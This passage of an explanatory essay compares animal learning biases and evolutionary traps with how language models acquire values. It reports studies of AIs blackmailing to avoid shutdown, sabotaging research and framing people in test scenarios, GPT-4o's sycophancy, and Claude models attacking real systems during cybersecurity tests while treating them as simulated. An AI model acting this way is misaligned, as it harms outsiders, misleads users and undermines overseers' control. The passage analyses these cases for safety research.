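| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, held-back scenarios |
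|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples worked just as well on the held-back scenarios, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Adding them also had a much larger effect than removing the bad examples. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had hardly read about AIs in such situations, whereas the good documents often show an AI considering the bad action and deciding against it. But both sets of scenarios have the same form, and the model only chose between two written actions, which is very different from acting.

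All four models then went through the same later training on about two million conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model pretrained on documents about good AIs kept its advantage after this training. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The added documents lowered average scores on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points and did not protect the model against emergent misalignment. Adding them only near the end of pretraining brought most of the benefit.

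The model seems to have already had this value. Later training slightly increased its rate of bad choices. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in that training, which dealt mostly with misuse by people and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by the AI. They tested the models only before and after the later training, so they did not measure how many examples any model needed.

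The best hint of readiness to learn comes from the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs. It started out worse than the model trained on ordinary text, at 51 against 45 per cent, but ended up better after identical further training, so that training changed it more. Tice and colleagues suggest, following earlier work on toxic text, that unwanted behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has seen a lot of it. If so, the text that gives a model the worst starting point could also make it learn faster. But this evidence comes from one training run per model and measurements at only two points.

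### Advice, a constitution and stories

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In a study that used this scenario and two others, in which an AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful actions |
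|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also discussing its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first kind of training, the AI always declined to do harm in situations very like the test. This helped surprisingly little, but it helped much more when the AI also explained its decision. In the last kind, the AI talked through a user's dilemma with them rather than facing one itself. For example, the user might have a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a rule. The quality of the AI's replies was crucial. Claude rewrote each draft to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful actions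 was 19 per cent.

The researchers also ran a broader automated audit, in which training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misconduct, although it had nearly eliminated harmful actions in the test itself. The model trained on advice did best in the audit. Training close to the test is therefore risky, because much of the misconduct remains but the test no longer reveals it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

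Training on three million tokens of advice had as much effect as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas. This is a difference in learning speed in Seligman's sense. But the comparison used the same model for both datasets, so it shows that advice is more effective training data, not that the model's earlier training had prepared it to learn more readily.

Kutasov and colleagues also took a model straight from pretraining and trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on a general set of conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator explaining how the AI kept calm or set a boundary.

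One reason the researchers expected this to work resembles preparedness. If documents describe a whole character in detail, fine-tuning on a few of its traits might bring out the rest. A model trained on documents that describe Claude as both candid and careful with private information could then learn candour from examples and become careful as well. It would need fewer examples than a model that had to learn each trait separately.

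Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and then put all four through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior. The three kept their head start, and the researchers report that training on the documents "interacts positively" with reinforcement learning and leads to a better final model. This design is suited to detecting readiness because the models differ in background but go through the same reinforcement learning. However, a better final model could also come from a head start followed by ordinary progress. A gap that widened during reinforcement learning, or fewer steps to the same improvement, would be evidence of readiness.

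The study does report faster learning in another experiment, in which the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to the training tasks. The model's scores on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests rose faster, even though the tools were of no use in the training tasks. Here too, the researchers had changed the training material rather than the model being trained.

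The model also seems not to have fully taken on the character it had read about, because it answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The difference remained when the researchers added good examples of the assistant's replies, and they found it even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Training a character

AI companies use *character training* to give an assistant traits such as curiosity or thoughtfulness, but they publish few details. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public version and used it to create 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones, in each of three small open-weight models.

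The researchers first write roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model then answers questions as the character these statements describe, and the researchers train a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. Finally, the smaller model writes about itself and talks with a copy of itself, and the researchers train it on 12,000 of these texts to fill in details of the character that the statements leave out.

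To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given their character only by a prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued from there. A classifier used to identify the character from the continuation scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.79 for a version trained without the last step.

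Training also suppressed traits that the statements never mentioned, if those traits conflicted with the character. But all these measurements come from finished models. Training for the loving character raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87. Because the models ended up so similar, it is hard to tell from their final scores which one learned the character most easily.

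The malicious character was trainable too, so the method itself doesn't favour good values. Because Maiya and colleagues used the same procedure for every character and published their data, other researchers could stop the training at regular intervals and count how many examples each character needs before it takes hold. A large difference between the loving and malicious characters would be a first step towards a Seligman scale for characters.

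### A preference for biological solutions

*Bioalignment* tries to instil an "innate preference" for biological solutions to engineering problems, in the hope that a model that sees great potential in biology will be inclined to preserve living things. The study gave models 50 problems, each with three biological and three synthetic approaches. To develop a new lightweight material, for example, one could study the club of the mantis shrimp or run computer simulations. The model estimated the chance that each approach would beat the best existing technology. Its score was its average estimate for the biological approaches minus its average for the synthetic ones.

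Llama 3.2 3B initially scored −0.141, meaning it rated the biological approaches about 14 percentage points lower. After training on 5.5 million tokens from biology papers, it scored −0.009. Qwen 2.5 3B's score rose from −0.111 to −0.057 after only about half a million tokens. Neither model lost much general ability.

The study tested Llama every 100 steps, so it shows how fast the score changed. The score rose from −0.141 to +0.063 within 200 steps, then stayed near zero for the next 900. But a single curve can't show that a model learns something readily. That requires a comparison, either with a second model that had different earlier training and was then trained on the same data, or with a second preference taught to the same model. Llama and Qwen don't provide this comparison because they received different amounts and kinds of data.

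In *Bioalignment*, training on questions and answers produced a score of +0.102, while training on plain text produced −0.008. But Kutasov and colleagues found that their model learned about its constitution better from documents than from conversations. The results may differ because they tested recall, while *Bioalignment* tested ratings. The *Bioalignment* figures are also rough, as the study's standard mixture scored 0.082 in one comparison and 0.028 in another.

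The proposed safety benefit depends on the preference surviving further training, which the study did not test. It is also doubtful that the score measures a value, because a model could forecast that spider silk will lead to a better material without favouring the survival of spiders.

### The same documents in a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported much weaker effects from Tice and colleagues' documents. Korbak, who had by then moved to OpenAI, led the work. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar subjects.

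On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, training on the good documents usually had about the same effect as training on the bad ones, and both models scored at least as well as the one trained on neither. The model trained on good documents did better on a blackmail test, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

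This is strong evidence that these stories do not by themselves give a capable model good values that carry over to different situations, but weaker evidence about whether they make such values easier to learn. OpenAI left safety examples out of the later training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the experiment could not have shown whether the stories made the model quicker to learn from such examples. Similarly, an experimenter could not discover a rat's bias towards taste without making the rat ill.

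OpenAI suggests that the bad documents, oddly, helped because they sped up later learning. Reading about alignment failures, whether in good or bad documents, may make those failures more salient to the model, so it learns good conduct from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. This would also fit the improvement Tice and colleagues saw in the model given the worst reading material. Nobody has tested this explanation, and OpenAI also mentions that models that have read a lot about AI safety may just be better at noticing when they are being tested.

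In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so these methods have not prevented all serious misconduct.

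Lindsey's general judgement is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' measurements, and it draws on what went wrong in practice, including in situations that nobody had thought to test. Training on advice about dilemmas improved conduct in three fictional scenarios and in an audit, so the improvement generalised to situations somewhat different from those in the training text. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the audit covers a limited set of failures. It seems that well-chosen text can improve a model's conduct well beyond the cases it describes, but that developers can't yet predict where the improvement will stop.

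The kind of text probably also matters. OpenAI used only short fictional cases about AIs in general. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and its reasons, and later training taught the model to answer as that character. No experiment has compared the two kinds of text in the same model, so this explanation of the different results is a guess.

### Counting the examples

To test whether pretraining can make a value easier to learn, researchers would need two models that differ only in their pretraining text about that value, say, admitting mistakes. They would first check that the models admit mistakes equally often, then fine-tune copies of each on 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples. If one model needed 10 examples to reach a set standard and the other needed 100, the difference in pretraining text would have made the value easier for the first model to learn.

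Equal starting points are important because a model that already behaves well has little room to improve, and final scores alone could make it look like a slow learner. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to teach models traits such as truthfulness. After 100 training steps, one open-weight model had improved broadly, but others improved much less. They suspect that the newer models had less left to gain, and also that the training data were not good enough for them.

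The researchers should also teach both models something unrelated, such as a rule about formatting dates. If the quicker model learned that faster too, its reading would merely have made it a better learner in general. They should also count the examples needed to teach each model to hide its mistakes. Ideally, the developer wants a model that learns candour quickly and concealment slowly, but the same reading might make both easier to learn, since the results with badly behaved AIs suggest that reading about a vice can sometimes help a model learn the opposite virtue.

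## When a built-in bias no longer fits the environment

A readiness to learn something quickly is useful only while the environment resembles the one that produced it. When it no longer does, there is a *mismatch*, and the bias misleads the learner. The learner may blame the wrong event, become attached to the wrong object, prefer an imitation to the real thing, or trust a signal that is no longer reliable. Each of these failures needs a different repair.

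### Ice cream before chemotherapy

Many cancer drugs cause nausea, which can make patients dislike an unusual food they ate shortly before. The psychologist Ilene Bernstein tested this in 1978 with children receiving chemotherapy. According to Roitman (2022), in *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*, hers was the first study to produce taste aversions in people experimentally.

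Some of the children ate an ice cream called Mapletoff, flavoured with maple and black walnut, before a treatment that causes nausea or vomiting. A second group played with a toy before such a treatment, and a third ate Mapletoff before drugs that do not upset the stomach. When Bernstein offered the ice cream weeks later, the first group chose to play with a toy instead. The other two groups ate it happily, so neither the ice cream nor the illness was enough by itself to cause the aversion. Months after the treatment, the children could choose between Mapletoff and another unusual flavour. All the groups ate about the same amount of ice cream in total, but the first group still avoided Mapletoff.

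For most of human history, vomiting after a meal was good evidence that the food was harmful. A drug can cause the same sickness when nothing is wrong with the food, but the bias still produces an aversion to it. Such aversions are also common outside hospitals. Bernstein's later *Development of food aversions during illness* cites two surveys in which 65 and 57 per cent of college-age people had one, and suggests that early experiences with alcohol may contribute.

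A network in training can also learn to pursue something that merely accompanied a reward, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run right instead of going for the coin. The researchers corrected this by moving the coin. Doctors can't separate meals from nausea so easily, but they may be able to choose which food patients learn to avoid. Patients who eat both new and familiar foods before becoming sick are more likely to develop an aversion to the new one, even if they ate it before the familiar one. Eating a distinctive sweet before treatment might therefore protect the rest of their diet.

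Inoculation prompting is similar, because the developer adds an instruction that can explain the bad examples. In both cases, the substitute has to be something the learner readily treats as the cause. Irrelevant instructions protected models much less well.

### An attachment to the wrong object

A chick that meets a person instead of a hen in its first days may become attached to people. Conservationists who raise cranes for release therefore often wear crane costumes and feed the chicks with a puppet shaped like an adult crane's head. This controls what the chicks see when they are most ready to learn, without changing their bias.

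Salmon can run into trouble even when they learn the right cue. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) describes how young salmon imprint on the chemical signature of their home stream and later follow it back to breed. Chemical pollution can interfere with this, and the fish are unlikely to switch to landmarks because they depend so heavily on smell. Controlling what the young fish imprint on would not help, because the problem arises long after the sensitive period.

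The nearest equivalent to imprinting in a language model is learning from pretraining text what an AI is like. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs to that text is like wearing a crane costume while raising chicks. But developers can still change the model's idea of an AI after pretraining, whereas a bird that has already imprinted on cranes is less likely to be affected if its keeper takes off the costume.

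### Beetles, bottles and flattery

Male Australian jewel beetles fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. In 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with brown beer bottles in Western Australia. Crew describes in *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* how they put four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted males within half an hour, and Gwynne and Rentz later saw four more males mount them. The beetles ignored bottles of other colours. Males on a brown bottle did not leave until someone removed them, though some fell off from heat exhaustion. Ants attacked one that was still trying to mate.

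The brown glass and the bumps around the base of the bottle reflected light much as a female's back does. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) say in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* that the males mistook the bottles for large, fertile females and ignored real ones nearby. A *supernormal stimulus*, an idea that goes back to the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, is an artificial signal that attracts an animal more strongly than the natural one. Gwynne and Rentz's four bottles attracted males, but measuring how much more attractive they were than females would require giving males a choice between the two.

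The beetle's rule works if large, brown, bumpy things are nearly always females. Training on human approval similarly depends on people usually liking good answers better than bad ones. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

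OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a provisional explanation. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

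In this comparison, the user is the beetle and the model is the bottle. People liked agreement before the model existed, and training adjusted the model's answers to appeal to that liking. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* similarly describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them. The bottle resembled a female by accident, but training on approval selects for whatever people approve of. This makes supernormal answers more likely, and more training can make them worse.

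OpenAI's user test missed the problem because it measured the same approval that the new reward had increased. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but their approval was no longer a reliable sign of quality. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good results with users.

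Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret advice they enjoyed at the time. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone may stay satisfied with a flattering belief for years. A separate measure, such as whether the advice was correct, would be harder to meet through flattery.

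### When an old signal stops being reliable

African penguins look for food where the water is cold and rich in chlorophyll, because such water used to contain plenty of sardines and anchovies. Overfishing has removed most of the fish off Namibia and western South Africa, but young penguins still migrate there. The cue is unchanged but no longer indicates plenty of fish, so this differs from cases where an animal responds to an exaggerated imitation of a natural cue.

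Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) introduced a general account of such cases in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*. Animals rely on cues to make decisions, and when humans suddenly change the environment, a cue may no longer predict the outcome it used to. An animal that keeps responding to the cue is in an *evolutionary trap*, called an *ecological trap* if the decision is about where to live.

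According to Robertson and Blumstein, researchers can show that a trap exists only by establishing that animals like the harmful option at least as much as an available better one, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well. An animal that takes the harmful option because it has no better one is not in a trap. The damage is greatest when animals prefer the harmful option, since they will then leave good places to reach it.

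Robertson and Blumstein found 43 studies that met this standard, covering 100 species. About half of these were threatened, compared with 12 per cent of birds and 20 per cent of mammals overall. This does not prove that traps endanger species, because researchers may study rare animals more often.

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives several reasons why animals often fail to unlearn a bias that no longer fits their environment. The first mistake may be fatal, or the animal may make the choice only once in its life. The animal may never see the result, like a frog that lays eggs in a pond and leaves before the pond dries up. An animal that avoids something harmless never discovers that it is harmless. And if an option has always brought rewards irregularly, a long series of failures looks like ordinary bad luck.

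Some of these obstacles also apply to AI models. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a mistake in one conversation doesn't improve its behavior in the next. Within a single long task, it can learn only from evidence it notices and interprets correctly.

### What a strong prior costs

A learner that starts with odds of 99 to 1 against the truth changes its mind after five trials that each favour the truth by 3 to 1. If it starts with odds of 9,999 to 1, it needs nine trials, because eight shift the odds by a factor of only 6,561. A learner that gives the truth a probability of zero never changes its mind, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

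If the prior is a hundred times stronger, an animal needs only four more trials to overcome it. How much those extra trials matter depends on how dangerous they are. If each mistaken trial has a 10 per cent chance of killing the animal, 59 per cent of animals survive five trials and 39 per cent survive nine. If the first mistake is always fatal, even a prior of 99 to 1 is too strong.

The calculation also assumes that the learner weighs the evidence correctly. Its bias could make it treat each piece as favouring the truth by only 1.1 to 1.

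| Starting odds against the truth | Trials needed at 3 to 1 | Trials needed at 1.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 5 | 49 |
| 9,999 to 1 | 9 | 97 |
| Truth given no chance at all | never | never |

Misreading evidence harms a learner much more than starting with a strong prior does. If the learner treats evidence against its mistaken belief as support for it, more evidence makes it more certain, and it never corrects the mistake.

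### Models that took the internet for a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* gave a first account of how several Claude models had entered outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to find a piece of secret information in an exercise about a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open.

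At that time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it published a longer assessment, in which it added a fourth incident and withdrew part of this explanation. It said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It found that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

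In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was connected to the real internet but repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. It described the security companies that reacted to its actions as part of the exercise. To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each piece separately to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1 per cent of its actions.

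Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so Anthropic thinks its models may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. This tendency looks like an evolutionary trap. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the environment was simulated, which was true in those cases. This behaviour became less common during training, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently, and Anthropic found no single cause.

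The trained expectation can't fully explain the difference, because the copies that recognised 79 per cent of the evidence had the same training. Most of the difference must have come from what was in the model's context during the task, including the statement about internet access and its own earlier reasoning. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the copies answered a direct question about each piece of evidence, while the original model often did not comment on whether its surroundings were real.

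The instruction can't be the whole explanation either. All four models were told they had no internet access, but only Mythos 5 and an internal research model concluded they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outside systems as part of the exercise, but never called them simulated. The models faced different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from their training.

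The instruction and the expectation probably worked together. In training, a prompt that describes an exercise reliably signals that nothing outside can be harmed. If so, the instruction mattered as much as it did because training had made it a reliable cue, just as cold water attracts penguins because it used to contain fish. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the same model the same evidence with and without the sentence about internet access, then repeat the test with a model trained on fewer simulations.

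Even together, they don't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to its most harmful plan, it said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs with these signs, compared with about 11 per cent without them. Yet it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs either way. An explicit statement that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from carrying out the plan, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

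The drive to finish the task seems to have been a separate cause. Soon after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged when asked that its actions might affect real systems. Later it did so much less often, although the evidence for a simulation had not grown stronger. The research model had looked for other targets after its own target shut down. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point and told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, it quit within four turns every time.

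Mythos 5 had a reason to stop even if it wasn't convinced that the internet was real. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was continuing. But even at 5 per cent, going ahead makes sense only if the possible harm is less than 19 times the benefit. Prey animals are often more cautious and flee from something that merely resembles a predator, because fleeing unnecessarily does them little harm, while failing to notice a real predator can kill them.

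### Changing the signal

According to Robertson and Blumstein, the male jewel beetles went back to mating with females after the manufacturer removed the bumps from its bottles. They did not have to learn anything to do so. Insects that normally lay their eggs in water also lay them on solar panels, which polarise light as water does. Adding a white grid to the panels removed almost all of the attraction for three families of insects.

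Newly hatched sea turtles find the ocean by its glow at night, and lamps on shore draw them the wrong way. Florida has encouraged towns and landowners to use shaded lamps and wavelengths that turtles cannot see, though some owners still refuse. After these and other conservation measures, counts of green turtle nests rose a hundredfold, but nobody knows how much of the increase is due to the lighting changes.

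These repairs work only if someone has identified the misleading cue and controls it. In the cybersecurity tests, the equivalent would have been to cut off internet access as intended, which Anthropic believes would have prevented the incidents. But a model that is safe only when its surroundings match its expectations will fail whenever someone sets them up wrongly.

### Teaching quolls to avoid toads

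Cane toads reached Australia in 1935 and have spread across the north of the country. Many native predators die after attacking them, because the toads' poison is very different from anything in local frogs. One is the northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial. A quoll that attacks a large toad usually dies before it can learn to avoid them.

In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) trained 31 young quolls by giving each a dead toad that was too small to be lethal and contained a chemical that causes nausea. Another 31 quolls received no training. In tests before release, four untrained males attacked a live toad behind wire mesh. Only one trained quoll bit a toad, and it let go at once without harming the toad.

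The researchers then put radio collars on the quolls and released them where toads lived.

| Quolls | Trained: estimated daily survival | Untrained: estimated daily survival |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Males | 0.88 | 0.58 |

These figures measure apparent survival, which does not fully distinguish quolls that died from those that left the area or disappeared for unknown reasons. A true daily survival of 0.58 would leave only about 2 per cent of untrained males alive after a week, but toads are known to have killed only five of the 17. The difference between the groups is better evidence than the figures themselves. O'Donnell and colleagues followed most animals only briefly, seven days on average, so the study can't show how long the protection lasts.

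The method uses one inherited bias to correct another. Quolls readily attack frog-like prey, including the toad, but they also readily blame illness on a new taste, so they can learn to avoid toads. The second bias made Bernstein's patients reject a harmless ice cream, but it helps quolls because the researchers paired illness with the taste of toad.

Training animals one by one can't protect a whole region. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, put out 2,395 baits for freshwater crocodiles in north-western Australia. They removed the poisonous parts from the toad baits and added lithium chloride to make the crocodiles sick. Over five days, the crocodiles learned to leave the toad baits alone but kept eating chicken, so they had not lost their appetite.

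When live toads arrived, many crocodiles died at a site without baits, but not at nearby baited sites. Managers left only one site unbaited because they expected heavy losses and wanted to protect as many animals as they could. Other differences between the sites could therefore explain part of the result. Where crocodiles could easily move between waterways, putting out baits again in later years helped, presumably because untrained animals kept arriving.

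Both projects depended on knowing about the danger in advance. The researchers also had a harmless version of the toad that was similar enough to the real one for the lesson to carry over. AI developers have a harder problem, because they can't prepare a model for a particular mistake nobody has thought of.

### Training models to doubt the setting

Developers can still vary the training so that no single expectation always works. Anthropic makes some ordinary tasks impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The model has to learn only that a task can fail and that it is allowed to stop, so it doesn't need to work out whether its surroundings are real.

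Anthropic had a few early versions of these environments when it trained Mythos 5, but it released a version of the model trained without them. There was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. To measure their effect, Anthropic later took a copy of the model from the middle of its training and continued training it with a wider range of these environments. It tested for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was 5.2 for the midpoint copy, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained on the wider range. Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

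Newer models also do better. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show what they would do on the real internet, and making the simulation more convincing only partly solves this problem. Quoll researchers could release their animals among real toads to see whether they had learned, but developers can't responsibly let a model harm real people for the same purpose.

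A designer could also limit how certain a model becomes. If its odds against an alternative never exceed 99 to 1, five pieces of evidence that each favour the alternative by 3 to 1 will always reverse its conclusion, however many simulations it has seen. But this works only if the model judges the evidence fairly, which Mythos 5 did not. The designer could have a separate copy judge each piece of evidence without seeing the task, since the copies in Anthropic's experiment were much better at recognising the real internet.

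A model that gives up its assumptions easily is also easier to deceive. The research model always stopped its attack when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that its surroundings were real, and never stopped when the inserted statement was that they were simulated. Someone who wants to misuse a model could supply false evidence as easily as a developer could supply true evidence.

The danger is smaller if the model's beliefs about its situation can change quickly while its values change slowly. A model should be able to discover within a few steps that what it took for a simulation is real, but persuading it that harming outsiders is acceptable should take far more steps. If it avoids harming anyone who might be real, mistaking a real situation for a simulation does much less damage. Values that change slowly are also harder for developers to correct, so this arrangement is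 safe only if the values are right to begin with.
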